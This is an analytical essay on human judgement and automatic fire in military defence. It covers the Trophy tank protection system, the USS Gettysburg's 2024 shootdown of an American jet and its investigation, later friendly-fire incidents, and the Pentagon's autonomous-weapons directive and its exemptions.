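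On 1 May Hezbollah published a video of a drone hitting a stationary Merkava, followed by footage from a second drone of the tank's ammunition exploding. The Washington Examiner's *Hezbollah scores first confirmed Merkava tank kill with an FPV drone* (2026) treats this as the first confirmed loss of a Merkava to an FPV drone. The loss does not show that Trophy tried to intercept the drone and failed, because the tank may have had an older version of the system or the crew may have switched it off.

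In June 2026 EuroTrophy, a joint venture that sells Trophy in Europe, offered a second type of radar that tracks slow objects better. Its demonstration tank also carried eight interceptor drones and a remotely controlled gun that could receive target data from Trophy. The same month Rafael announced a partnership to develop another interceptor drone, Iron Wasp, according to Defense Mirror's *Israel's Rafael, SpearUAV to Develop Anti-FPV drone Interecptor, Iron Wasp* (2026). In November Israel and the United States held a joint trial of 20 systems against drones, the Israeli Ministry of Defense announced.

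These changes weaken the argument that a person has no time to decide. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour takes about 11 seconds to cover 300 metres. A crew member could use those seconds to check whether the drone is Israeli. This check matters because Israel's Defense Ministry ordered some 5,000 similar drones for the army's ground forces in 2025 (Fabian, 2026, *Fatal Hezbollah attack exposes gaps in IDF preparedness for first-person view drones*). If several drones attack at once, or the radar finds one late, the crew may again have to rely on automatic fire. A gun or an interceptor drone can also hurt people much further from the tank than Trophy's original launcher can.

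Egozi reports in *AI Supercharges Rafael's TROPHY Active Protection System* that Rafael has also added artificial intelligence to the steps from detection to the decision to fire. Egozi reports faster responses but gives no test results. If a trained model replaces simple limits on speed and direction, it may separate drones from birds more reliably, but commanders may find it harder to predict what will make the system fire.

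### The argument from munitions as targets

People object less to automatic interception on tanks than to most other automatic fire, largely because the target is a munition. Destroying a grenade does not in itself kill anyone. If the computer mistakes a bird for a grenade, the tank wastes an interceptor, whereas a comparable mistake by Aegis or Patriot can kill a pilot.

The computer's decision is also easier because a grenade's speed and path, like those of a missile heading for a ship, are nearly all the evidence that matters. Trophy's original launcher has a much shorter range than Phalanx and covers only the tank's immediate surroundings. Each interception is over in an instant, and the system does not seek out targets. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons makes a similar allowance for systems that defend vehicles with people aboard.

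These are good reasons to let a computer select the target, but weaker reasons to ignore everyone else nearby, because tanks often fight in streets where people live, while warships usually have open water around them.

### People beside the tank

Leonardo DRS says that Trophy limits harm to bystanders with a "non-explosive" intercept. Defense Update describes the interceptor as a set of explosively formed penetrators, which are pieces of metal that an explosive charge shapes and throws. Both descriptions can be true if Leonardo DRS means that the metal does not explode when it strikes. The metal still endangers people near the tank, as does the grenade's warhead if the interception sets it off.

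Breaking Defense reported Rafael's assurance that Trophy would not "accidentally shred friendly troops". Even rare accidents would add up over a long war. If, hypothetically, one interception in 100 injured somebody nearby, 3,000 interceptions would injure about 30 people. Rafael's assurance is hard to check in a war because fragments from an interception can cause wounds similar to those from an ordinary grenade explosion. Seven of the American tests in 2017 measured the danger to soldiers on foot, but DOT&E's public report does not include the results.

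Without Trophy, a grenade fired at a tank would usually hit it and explode, which could hurt the same bystanders and also kill the crew, so an interception may make everyone safer. But Cranny-Evans notes that the warheads on Hezbollah's drones, taken from a common type of rocket-propelled grenade, are unlikely to do much damage to a heavy vehicle's best-protected parts. If a grenade is about to strike thick frontal armour, intercepting it may expose a person on the pavement to a greater risk than the small one it spares the crew.

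Someone with time to think might let that grenade hit the armour, but Trophy fires if the projectile endangers the vehicle, and the crew cannot intervene in 0.36 seconds. The commander therefore has to weigh the danger to bystanders before the tank enters the street. The commander can order infantry to keep their distance, and they will know why, but civilians behind a garden wall have had no warning, and the commander may not know they are there.

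## USS Gettysburg and the Red Sea campaign, 2023 to 2025

From late 2023 to 2025, the captains of American warships in the Red Sea repeatedly had to judge incoming missiles and drones. They usually had a minute or two for a cruise missile and several minutes for a drone, whereas a tank crew has no time to judge a grenade before Trophy fires at it. Early on 22 December 2024, Captain Justin Hodges of the cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook two returning American jets for cruise missiles and fired at both. His first missile destroyed an F/A-18F Super Hornet, whose two crew members ejected safely. The second narrowly missed another Super Hornet.

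Rear Admiral Kavon Hakimzadeh oversaw the Navy's investigation. The Navy released his team's 152-page report in December 2025, with many passages blacked out.

### Attacks every other day

The Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement that controls much of Yemen, began attacking ships in the Red Sea soon after the Gaza war started in October 2023. By the night of the Gettysburg's mistake 14 months later, they had tried to hit US Navy forces more than 200 times, or about once every two days, according to a chart from the investigation described by Marine Corps Times. A Navy officer quoted in The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* said more than 30 American surface warships had taken part in the fighting.

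How long captains had to decide depended on which weapon the Houthis fired. A drone flying at 100 knots takes 12 minutes to cover 20 nautical miles, long enough to ask the carrier whether it has an aircraft at that position, but a 600-knot cruise missile takes two minutes. Fortune (2024) reported that Houthi fire had sometimes left sailors only seconds to decide. Captains also knew that a missile had come within a mile of the USS Gravely before its Phalanx gun stopped it.

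The standing rules allowed these captains to defend American forces on their own authority, but not foreign merchant ships, which the American mission also covered. Hodges needed no wider authority on 22 December because he believed the missiles threatened American ships.

### A carrier group with little practice

The Gettysburg ran air defence for the strike group of the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman, but the cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). A shortage of fuel ships on the US East Coast had also cut a planned ten-day group exercise to two days. One strike group official told investigators that the group had no chance to find out what did not work and try something else. The Truman entered the Red Sea about a week before the incident,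 and the Gettysburg rejoined it there on 18 December.

On 21 December the group launched its first strikes on Houthi targets in Yemen. The Gettysburg's crew had not taken part in the planning. The air wing prepared an air-defence briefing, but the group's air and missile defence commander had not fully approved it and some of the units involved never received it. Investigators found that members of the cruiser's watch team did not understand the timing of the strikes, how the aircraft would leave and return, or how the Houthis might respond.

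The Houthis fired drones and anti-ship cruise missiles at the group sooner than the crew expected. Commanders then reassigned some of the strike aircraft to defend the ships. Hodges told investigators that this surprised him and that he called his superiors to voice concern. He therefore knew that friendly jets were no longer following the original plan, even if he did not know where each one was.

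### Three ways to recognise a friendly jet

An Aegis ship like the Gettysburg can normally recognise a jet from its own carrier in three ways. The jet's transponder answers the ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) query. The jet also reports its position and identity over Link 16, the data link that connects American ships and aircraft. Finally, the crew should know from the flight plan and radio messages when to expect the jet.

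IFF and Link 16 were both unreliable on the Gettysburg. Several sailors told investigators that the IFF system often failed. It displayed old replies, did not show replies in the encrypted military mode, and did not match replies with tracks from a network that combines several ships' radar data. The strike group had done almost nothing about these failures. Link 16 had worked poorly for weeks, and on 21 December it went down for about three hours, coming back more than two hours before the shooting. But Bradley Martin, a retired Navy captain at the RAND Corporation, said in Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* that the ship also had faults in the system that handles aircraft's reports of their own positions.

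The crew's radar picture was also incomplete. Because the Gettysburg's helicopter was landing, the crew had to reduce the coverage of the ship's main radar until shortly before the shots. A radar aircraft overhead might have filled the gap, but its radar had a fault. Jets that the crew would otherwise have tracked for many miles may therefore have appeared on their screens as new contacts, already close to the ship.

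A new watch also took over in the combat information centre while the jets were returning. These sailors did not know that the IFF system was faulty, which made a missing reply much weaker evidence of a threat. If a working system missed, say, one friendly reply in 20, silence would be 20 times as likely from a missile as from a friendly jet, and a crew would have good reason to be suspicious. If the system is not working at all, silence is equally likely from both and is no evidence either way.

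### Two missiles in a minute

The investigation puts the two launches at 11.25 and 11.26 pm on 21 December in Zulu time, the military name for Greenwich Mean Time. In Yemen, three hours ahead, it was already the 22nd. Other published times differ, mostly because they use different time zones.

| Source of the time | Time as published | Greenwich Mean Time |
|---|---|---|
| The Navy's investigation | 11.25 to 11.26 pm Zulu, 21 December | 23:25 to 23:26 |
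| A Navy official quoted by USNI News | About 3 am local, or 7 pm on the US East Coast | About 00:00 |
| The War Zone | Shortly before 2 am local | Shortly before 23:00, if local means Yemen |

The official's two figures agree with each other and are about half an hour later than the investigation's, a plausible difference for an early estimate in round numbers. The War Zone's time is harder to explain. It may come from a clock set to Egyptian time, an hour behind Yemen's, which would have read 1.25 am. The investigation's times are the most reliable because the investigators had the ships' records.

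The crew of the first jet saw the launch as they approached the carrier to land. They had been looking for a Houthi drone and assumed that the Gettysburg was shooting at it. Then the missile reached the top of its climb and turned towards them. They ejected just before it hit. Their jet was set up as a tanker and had recently refuelled the second jet, so Task & Purpose is probably wrong that the first crew was returning from airstrikes.

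The second crew saw the explosion and then another missile coming at them. Business Insider reported that they made several mayday calls. The pilot lit the afterburners but waited before ejecting, and the missile's motor burned out. The Aviationist says the missile missed by 100 feet, and the crew estimated one to two lengths of their aircraft, or about 60 to 120 feet. The Gettysburg's crew also targeted a third jet but did not fire.

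### What other people knew

Investigators quoted by The Washington Times (2025) said "multiple data points" should have shown the Gettysburg's crew that the contacts were friendly jets. Others in the strike group also had, or soon received, information that would have helped Hodges.

| Information | Who had it | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The plan for the aircraft's return | The air wing | The Gettysburg's crew did not help to write it, and the watch team did not understand it |
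| The IFF faults | Sailors who had seen the system fail | Nobody reported the faults properly up the chain or told the new watch |
| Some jets had not yet landed | The carrier and the jets' crews | Some messages went unacknowledged, and watchstanders on the Gettysburg thought all the jets were back |
| Symbols for friendly aircraft at the position of a supposed missile | The strike group's military lawyer, at 23:25 | The group's staff gave no order to stop firing for almost five minutes |
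| A radio call of "Stop shooting at us" | People listening to that voice circuit | Crews ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire |

The first three items could have prevented both shots. The last two came too late to prevent the first launch, and a quick reaction to them might have saved only the second jet.

Investigators concluded that watchstanders across the strike group "possessed sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident". They blamed a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for challenging a colleague's or superior's mistake and persisting until that person responds. The Navy had taught crews to correct one another since the research that followed the Vincennes disaster. The Gettysburg's crew had trained and been certified in forceful backup but did not use it during the incident.

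That conclusion can be true despite the equipment faults, because "across the strike group" includes people outside the Gettysburg, and information helps a captain only if somebody passes it on. Together, a sailor who knew about the IFF fault and a planner who knew the jets' route could have saved both aircraft, but neither had all the information alone.

### How an unknown contact became a missile

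According to The Aviationist, the jets appeared on the Gettysburg's screens as "unknown" contacts, and the team in the combat information centre believed they were cruise missiles. The team made this identification themselves, whereas the Patriot crew in 2003 had accepted a wrong label from their computer.

Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that investigators criticised people throughout the chain of command for trusting the accuracy of the information from the ship's technology. The crew trusted the lack of a friendly label because they wrongly assumed that IFF and Link 16 were working. This differs from most examples of automation bias, in which people believe an alarm.

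Calling the contacts missiles also meant that Hodges no longer had to judge hostile intent, because a missile in flight is already a hostile act.

Mistaking the jets for missiles also made the time to respond seem shorter. A jet returning to a carrier might fly at 250 knots, slowing to about 150 on its final approach. At 250 knots, it takes nearly five minutes to cover 20 nautical miles, while a 600-knot missile takes two. A crew who believed they were watching a missile would have thought they had less than half the time they really had. The crew could also have noticed the mistake from the jets' speed, unless the jets were still flying fast when the crew classified them.

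Several things made Hodges more likely to make this mistake. The Houthis had fired cruise missiles at the group a few hours earlier, and according to Business Insider there was confusion over whether the attack had ended. A jet coming in to land flies towards the carrier, as an incoming missile would. A real missile, if not shot down, could also have killed many more people than the two aboard each jet, since a carrier like the Truman has about 5,000 people on board. But with so much at stake, Hodges also had good reason to ask the carrier whether all its jets had landed.

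Hodges made each decision to shoot, so the computer did not select and attack a target on its own. Whether an automatic rule would have prevented firing on the jets depends on the rule's minimum target speed and how much the jets had slowed to land.

### Almost five minutes without an order

The Navy uses the code word "Bittersweet" for possible friendly fire. Any warning came too late for the first jet, but the strike group's staff had about a minute to prevent the second launch. Command by negation relies on superiors to stop an action they can see is wrong, and the investigators found that the admiral in charge of the strike group should have stopped the second launch.

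The duty officer on the group's staff, known as the battle watch captain, could have given the Gettysburg several orders, including to hold fire, which in American air defence normally also means destroying any missile already in flight. That might have protected the second jet even after the launch. Investigators found that he gave no such order for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement.

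A minute is short, but the staff had reason to object because their lawyer had seen friendly symbols. But people were confused about what the Gettysburg was shooting at, and an order to stop would have been disastrous if a missile had been behind the jets. An officer in that position might reasonably have told the Gettysburg to stop engaging those contacts, leaving it free to shoot at others.

The delay weakens the case for relying on a superior's silence as a check, because Hodges could not have told whether a silent staff had examined the contacts and agreed with him or had not yet worked out what was happening.

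### "Neither reasonable nor prudent"

The investigators judged Hodges's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". They found that he had "low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it. They assessed his decision against the "totality of information" available to him, not only what his watchstanders told him.

That standard fits the test for an imminent threat in the American standing rules. It is stricter than the one Rear Admiral Fogarty applied to the captain of the Vincennes, whose actions he judged prudent given the crew's mistaken reports. A strict test encourages captains to make sure information reaches them, but it could be unfair if it blamed them for facts they had no practical way of learning in time.

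The investigators partly answered this objection. They said that earlier actions and decisions, "both in and beyond his control", had constrained Hodges, and that people at several levels could have prevented the shots. They cited faults in the IFF and Link 16 systems and poor proficiency among watchstanders on the ship and across the group. Fatigue and other physical and psychological factors may also have affected the watch team. But they also said that Hodges could have understood and reduced both the equipment faults and the lack of proficiency. This is the best argument for holding him responsible, because a captain who knows that his IFF is unreliable can demand other evidence before firing. It therefore matters how much Hodges knew about the faults. The watch did not know about them, which suggests that the ship had no dependable way of keeping its decision-makers informed.

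Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who signed off on the investigation, accepted some of the blame. He wrote that as fleet commander he had failed to assess the total risk in the strike group, given the state of its equipment and training. He believed an accurate assessment would have led people to question more and support one another better. His admission matters because Hodges did not choose to shorten the group exercise, and the Navy sent the ship into combat despite known faults.

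The official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists three contributing causes: too little joint training, a lack of forceful backup on the cruiser and a lack of cohesion across the group. It omits the IFF and Link 16 faults, so someone who read only the summary could easily conclude that poor teamwork alone caused the accident.

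### Repairs, retraining and undisclosed penalties

Navy officials told reporters that they had since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis. The IFF problem affected ships across the fleet, not just the Gettysburg or other cruisers, so other captains had been fighting with a similar weakness in their equipment. The officials said the software repairs were still under way in December 2025. The Navy also started 15 training initiatives, and Hakimzadeh recommended sending the report to dozens of units.

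Better software should mean fewer friendly jets that appear as unknown, but it will not help a crew whose members do not know when a system has failed. A rule that each watch must report faults in the identification systems to the next watch and to the captain would help them more. Joint training is harder to guarantee because it needs ships, fuel and time that the Navy may not have. A senior official said that 18,000 positions at sea were unfilled, though he also said that the fleet does not certify ships to deploy unless they have the people, training and equipment they need.

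The Navy has not disclosed how it disciplined the people involved. Hodges left the Gettysburg in January 2025, about a month after the incident. Marine Corps Times and The War Zone report that the Navy relieved him, but in naval usage that word can mean either a dismissal or an ordinary handover. The Washington Times reports that he had completed a standard two-year tour and that the published investigation does not say whether the Navy removed him for cause. The Fleet Forces summary suggests an ordinary handover. It says the Navy relieved the Truman's captain after a collision because of "a loss of confidence in his ability to command", but makes no similar statement about Hodges.

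A senior officer told reporters that the Navy had taken accountability actions "across all the operators involved" but felt no obligation "to publish those results to the world". Keeping penalties private protects those penalised and may encourage witnesses to be candid in later investigations. But Kirk Lippold, who commanded the destroyer USS Cole when al-Qaeda bombed it in 2000, argued that the public and Congress need to know who was held accountable. The aircrew seem to have shared some of his concern. Investigators found that details of the shooting reached social media because the aircrew were upset that nobody appeared to be held accountable or to be preventing it from happening again.

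After Tarnak Farm, by contrast, the Air Force posted Schmidt's reprimand online. Captains who read the Gettysburg report know that the Navy considered the decision unreasonable, but they don't know what consequences Hodges faced.

### The Hessen and the American drone

In February 2024, ten months before technical faults on the Gettysburg helped to destroy a jet, the German frigate Hessen mistakenly fired at an American MQ-9 Reaper, a large unmanned aircraft. Business Insider reported that the missiles never reached the drone because the Hessen's radar system malfunctioned.

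The Hessen's mistake is easier to understand in one respect, because the Houthis also used drones, and a ship's crew could more easily mistake a Reaper, a slow propeller aircraft, for an attack drone than mistake a jet for a cruise missile. But a slow aircraft also gives a crew more time to check. At 200 knots, it takes six minutes to cover 20 nautical miles, and a call to American forces in that time might have established whose it was.

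Nobody was aboard the Reaper, so the worst likely result was the loss of an expensive aircraft. The lower risk to life could justify requiring less certainty before firing at a contact that a crew has good reason to believe is unmanned. But an unmanned aircraft also lacks a safeguard, because it has no crew to see a missile and call for the shooting to stop.

A count of aircraft lost understates how often ships misidentify them. The crews of the Hessen and the Gettysburg fired at three friendly aircraft between them but destroyed only one, a jet hit by the Gettysburg. Three is still few compared with the more than 200 Houthi attacks on the US Navy alone. These figures can't be used to calculate a reliable error rate, however, because one attack may involve several drones and missiles, and a crew that targets a friendly aircraft but does not fire may never appear in a public report.

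### Friendly fire in the 2026 war with Iran

On 2 March 2026, the third day of the war with Iran, friendly fire again brought down American aircraft, this time three US Air Force F-15E fighters over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected safely. US Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences and said that Kuwait had acknowledged the incident. It described an active battle in which Iran was attacking with aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. The Congressional Research Service (2026) also lists all three as destroyed by friendly fire.

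It is less clear who fired. *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, cites people familiar with the matter who said at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 was probably responsible. CENTCOM declined to comment while it investigated. The two accounts may be compatible, because fighters that guard a country's airspace can count as part of its air defences. If the sources are right, a pilot probably made the mistake rather than the crew of a ground battery.

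The loss of three aircraft in one episode suggests that whoever fired repeated a mistaken identification before anyone could correct it, as the Gettysburg's crew did. In both cases, the shooting continued after the first explosion. A crew who believe that several missiles or enemy aircraft are attacking may see a hit as success and move on to the next contact.

In a more recent case, the pilot of a US F-16 ejected near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026 after what CENTCOM called "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). The pilot survived. Iranian forces had just launched drones and missiles at merchant ships and American forces in the area, much as the Houthis had attacked the Truman's group before the Gettysburg fired. CENTCOM's finding is preliminary, and Slayton notes that it was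 unclear whether anything hit the F-16. Investigators still have to establish what the other aircraft's crew thought they were attacking, and whether they were acting in self-defence or on orders to attack a declared enemy.

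## The Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09 is the US Defense Department's policy on weapons that can select or attack targets with some independence from their operators. It was first issued in November 2012, and the latest public version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), took effect in January 2023. The directive governs how the armed forces design, test, buy and use these weapons, while the rules of engagement govern when a commander may fire. A captain who switches on an automatic mode must follow both.

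The directive also covers guided weapons whose targets a person chooses, such as the missiles that the captain of the USS Gettysburg fired at two American jets. It requires displays that give operators "transparent feedback on system status". This requirement is meant to prevent situations like the one on the Gettysburg, where the new watch did not know that the ship's IFF system was failing.

### Three classes of weapon

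The directive classifies a weapon by who selects its targets.

| Class | Who selects the target | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | An operator | Aegis in Semi-Auto |
| Autonomous | The weapon, once a person has activated it | Harpy, an Israeli drone that searches for radars and destroys them |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon, but an operator can step in and stop it | Aegis in Auto-Special |

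The third class is a subset of the second. Weapons of the second class, such as Harpy, are older than the debate about them. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) dates Harpy to the early 1990s.

In a semi-autonomous weapon, the computer may find, track and identify possible targets, rank them, time the shot and guide the missile, as long as an operator decides which targets to attack. The Patriot battery that shot down the British Tornado fits this description if, as Scharre says, it was in semi-automatic mode and a person approved the shot. Under the directive, a crew that accepts a computer's misidentification has still selected the target.

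Operators may also select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks. A general class, such as every tank of a certain model, does not count. By this test, an Auto-Special rule against low, fast contacts from the north-west leaves the selection to the computer, even if the captain thinks of the rule as a decision to fire.

Just Security argues that the department has not explained how tightly bounded a group of targets must be. The ban on general classes partly addresses this complaint, but it does not resolve the article's best example, in which a commander sends a swarm of drones to attack a tank formation and the tanks scatter in the 20 minutes before the drones arrive. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, it is unclear whether the commander or the drones selected them.

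A weapon's class also depends on how the armed forces intend to use it. The Altius drones made by the American company Anduril can recognise and track targets themselves, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must approve each attack. Used this way, the drones are semi-autonomous, but they would be autonomous if their users let them attack without this approval.

### No rule that a person must approve every shot

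The directive's central requirement is that a weapon's design must leave the people in charge of it "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. It does not require a human to approve each shot, although many people believe that American policy does. The directive does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security, American diplomats at the United Nations said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the circumstances.

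A commander can exercise judgement when activating a weapon as well as when approving a shot. A captain who has checked the airspace and puts Phalanx in automatic mode for ten minutes may therefore meet the directive's standard, even though nobody approves each burst. Trophy would be useless if someone had to approve each shot.

Other provisions of the directive give the standard more substance:

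- The weapon must finish an attack within the time and area that its commander and operator intend, or else stop or ask for further instructions.
- Testers must try it in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts.
- The armed services must certify that operators have the training to exercise judgement.
- Everyone who authorises, directs or operates it must follow the law of war and the rules of engagement.

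These requirements help a commander predict what the weapon will do, but they do not set a minimum time for a decision or specify what evidence the operator must have. Officials could in principle approve a system that gives its crew one minute to decide and one symbol on a screen as evidence, which is roughly what the Patriot crew had.

Also according to Just Security, a natural reading of the directive is that the US military does not currently authorise any fully autonomous offensive weapon. This reading goes further than the text, which does not ban such weapons and sets out a procedure for approving them.

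### The senior review

Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the weapons enter service. The under secretary for policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both approvals. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering for the first approval and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second.

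At the first stage, the officials examine the design and test plans. They check that people will be able to exercise judgement, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review. At the second stage, they look for evidence from tests and check that trained operators can understand the weapon and switch it off, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. A substantially different algorithm, mission or set of targets requires a new review.

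The Deputy Secretary of Defense may waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Under the Department of Defense's 2012 version of the directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a waiver could not remove the legal review. The 2023 version drops that limit, but a separate paragraph that the waiver does not cover still requires legal reviews of all these weapons. LawAI's *AI Governance in the FY26 NDAA* lists a policy on these waivers among the notable provisions of the defence act for fiscal year 2026.

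The officials do their work months or years before anyone fires the weapon in combat. They might notice a confusing display or an untested data link, but they cannot correct a watch officer who misjudges a contact.

### The exemption for platforms with people aboard

The directive exempts some autonomous weapons from the senior review. The most important exemption for a ship's captain or tank commander covers operator-supervised weapons that engage "materiel targets for local defense to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks". These weapons may defend a base with people in it or a "platform with onboard personnel", which includes ships, aircraft and vehicles.

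An exempt weapon must still pass its tests and a legal review and meet the standard of human judgement. Officials must also document why it qualifies for the exemption. Permission to fire still has to come from the rules of engagement, not from the exemption.

**Local defence.** The directive sets no maximum distance for "local" defence. Phalanx is clearly local because its range is short. Aegis is harder to classify, because its missiles may fly many miles to protect another ship. The 2023 text allows "networked defense", in which the weapon need not be on the platform it protects. "Local" therefore seems to limit what the weapon may defend more than how far its missiles may travel. On this reading, the directive would rule out sending an autonomous weapon to hunt for missile launchers on the enemy's coast.

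**The attack must be time-critical or a saturation attack.** The directive defines neither term. A sea-skimming missile that leaves the captain 37 seconds to launch is time-critical. A single slow drone 20 nautical miles away is not, but 30 of them at once could be a saturation attack. This condition is the best justification for the exemption because it limits automatic fire to attacks that people have too little time to handle.

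The exemption applies to the weapon's intended use, not to each shot, so a weapon does not lose it by once firing at a friendly jet by mistake. If commanders want to use the weapon regularly for something else, such as shooting at slow boats that approach one at a time, the regional combatant commander must make sure that it has specific approval.

Under the directive's definition of supervision, an operator must be able to stop the weapon "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", which may be after the first shot. If Trophy fires at a bird, switching it off afterwards is probably soon enough, as long as nobody was standing nearby. If a Patriot battery in automatic mode fires at a friendly jet, the operator has to abort the interceptor before it arrives. The definition is therefore much more demanding for weapons whose first mistake could kill someone. It covers only what the weapon is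 designed to allow, and does not guarantee that an operator will have enough information to know when to step in.

The targets must be materiel, the military term for equipment. The 2012 version allowed any target but prohibited "selecting humans as targets". Both wordings exclude a gun that automatically fires at people on foot, but neither makes clear whether equipment with people inside is a permitted target. On a literal reading, a computer that selects a boat by its speed and course has selected equipment, even though the shot may kill everyone aboard. A stricter reader could object that nobody can sink an occupied boat without attacking its occupants. The drafters probably intended the literal reading, because they could easily have written "munitions" or "uncrewed targets". That reading weakens the usual moral argument for automatic defence, that the machine destroys only other weapons.

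| | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | A "human" | An "operator" |
| Permitted targets | Any, except humans selected as targets | Materiel |
| Kind of attack | Time-critical or saturation | The same |
| Defence of crewed platforms | By weapons on board | By weapons on board or elsewhere on a network |
| Defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels | No exemption | Exempt under separate, looser conditions |

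Michael Horowitz, the official who led the 2023 revision, called it "not a major policy change", Inside Defense reported. The Pentagon's own announcement, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), described the core as unchanged. In *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment*, Klare (2023) wrote that the revision seemed designed to make it easier to bring autonomous weapons into service. These views are compatible, because the standard of human judgement kept almost exactly the same wording but more weapons can now avoid the senior review.

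### Defending vehicles and vessels with nobody aboard

The largest addition is a separate exemption for operator-supervised weapons that defend "remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and/or vessels" deployed on operations. The target must again be materiel, but the Department of Defense did not repeat the requirements for local defence and for a time-critical or saturation attack. A weapon that protects a machine can therefore avoid the senior review more easily than one that protects a crew. The Department does not explain this difference in the directive, and the value of human life cannot explain it.

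Supervision is also harder to guarantee when the operator is somewhere else, because the radio link may fail or an enemy may jam it. Under the 2012 version, if a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform lost communications, it could attack only targets that an authorised operator had already selected. The 2023 version has no such sentence.

The directive's definitions partly make up for the omission. A weapon designed to choose its own targets when the link fails has an autonomous mode, so it does not qualify for the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons. It should not count as operator-supervised, because an operator without a link cannot stop it. It would then need the senior review. But a manufacturer might argue that the weapon is designed for supervision and that the link usually works, an argument that was harder to make under the 2012 rule.

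### One boat approaching two vessels

Suppose that in peacetime a speedboat with four people aboard approaches an American destroyer at 40 knots and ignores radio calls. The crew notices it four nautical miles away, and the captain wants to decide whether to fire before it is within one mile, which leaves four and a half minutes. Now suppose the same boat approaches an uncrewed patrol vessel in the same way. An operator on shore supervises the vessel, whose gun has an automatic mode.

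| | Crewed destroyer | Uncrewed vessel |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges hostile intent? | The captain, with help from lookouts, radar and radio | The operator or a commander on shore, through cameras and a data link; nobody if the link fails |
| Who has authority to fire? | The captain, under the standing rules | The commander of the unit that operates the vessel, if the rules treat the vessel as part of that unit |
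| Is there a life to defend? | About 300 people aboard | Nobody aboard, though there may be people nearby |
| Does the exemption cover an automatic gun? | Doubtful, because one boat leaves time to decide | Probably, if the operator can stop the gun |

The exemption matters only if the navy wants the destroyer's gun to select boats automatically, because a gun that a sailor on board aims and fires is not acting autonomously. A single boat four and a half minutes away is hardly a time-critical attack, although ten boats from several directions might be a saturation attack. The directive does not require either kind of attack for the uncrewed vessel, so a gun intended for use against single boats could be exempt there.

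The exemption does not make it right to fire at this boat. Its speed and course would fit a suicide attack, but the driver could also be a thief, a smuggler in a hurry or a fisherman who wants a closer look at a ship with nobody on it. A gun that fires at any fast boat on a closing course would fire at all of them. A person can use the loudspeaker, turn the vessel to see whether the boat follows, or look for weapons through the camera.

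The commander on shore can also wait and see, which would be far more dangerous for the destroyer's captain. In 2000, suicide bombers in a small boat killed 17 sailors on the USS Cole. If the commander waits, the navy loses an uncrewed vessel if the four people turn out to be bombers, but four lives are saved if they turn out to be fishermen. Waiting is riskier if the vessel is shielding a crewed ship, or if it carries missiles that the people in the boat could steal and use.

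### Whether a machine can have a right of self-defence

The American standing rules seem to allow defending the uncrewed vessel, because their clause on force that hinders the mission could cover boarding the vessel or towing it away. Corn's objection to that clause is particularly strong when only a machine is at risk.

Lawyers developed the main theories of unit self-defence with crews and soldiers in mind, and the theories give different results when there is no crew. On Dinstein's view, the commander exercises the state's own right, which applies even when no one is aboard. But the attack must then amount to an armed attack on the United States, and the most helpful precedent, the *Oil Platforms* case, concerned the mining of a crewed frigate.

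Trumbull's examples of the customary right, such as soldiers under fire in a barracks, involve people in danger, so it is uncertain whether the custom extends to an empty boat. Corn's theory is the easiest to extend to one, because if the authority comes from the government's rules, the Secretary of Defense can decide which machines a commander may defend. The force must still be reasonable in relation to the harm, which makes it hard to justify killing four people to save a replaceable vessel.

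The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines a warship partly by its having a commissioned commander and a crew under military discipline. Lawyers disagree about whether an operator on shore can satisfy that definition. An uncrewed vessel that is not a warship may still be immune from seizure as a government ship. That immunity makes it unlawful for others to take the vessel, but does not settle how much force its owner may use to keep it.

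Governments have sometimes openly weighed lives against machines. After Iran shot down an unmanned American surveillance aircraft in June 2019, President Donald Trump said he had called off a retaliatory strike because it might have killed 150 people, which he considered disproportionate to the loss of a drone. He was deciding on national retaliation and had time to think, whereas the designers and commanders of an automatic gun on an uncrewed vessel would have to choose the balance between lives and equipment beforehand.

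### The order to revise the directive

On 5 June 2026 Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. The order is in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers the use of artificial intelligence (AI) in national security generally. The memorandum specifies no change to the standard of human judgement, the senior review or the exemptions. It requires agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also requires rigorous testing and systems that people can control.

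No revised directive appeared to be public by 8 December 2026, three months after the deadline. The Pentagon may be late, or it may have issued a revision without releasing it. The memorandum also called for a classified annex, so some of the new policy may stay secret even if the directive is released.

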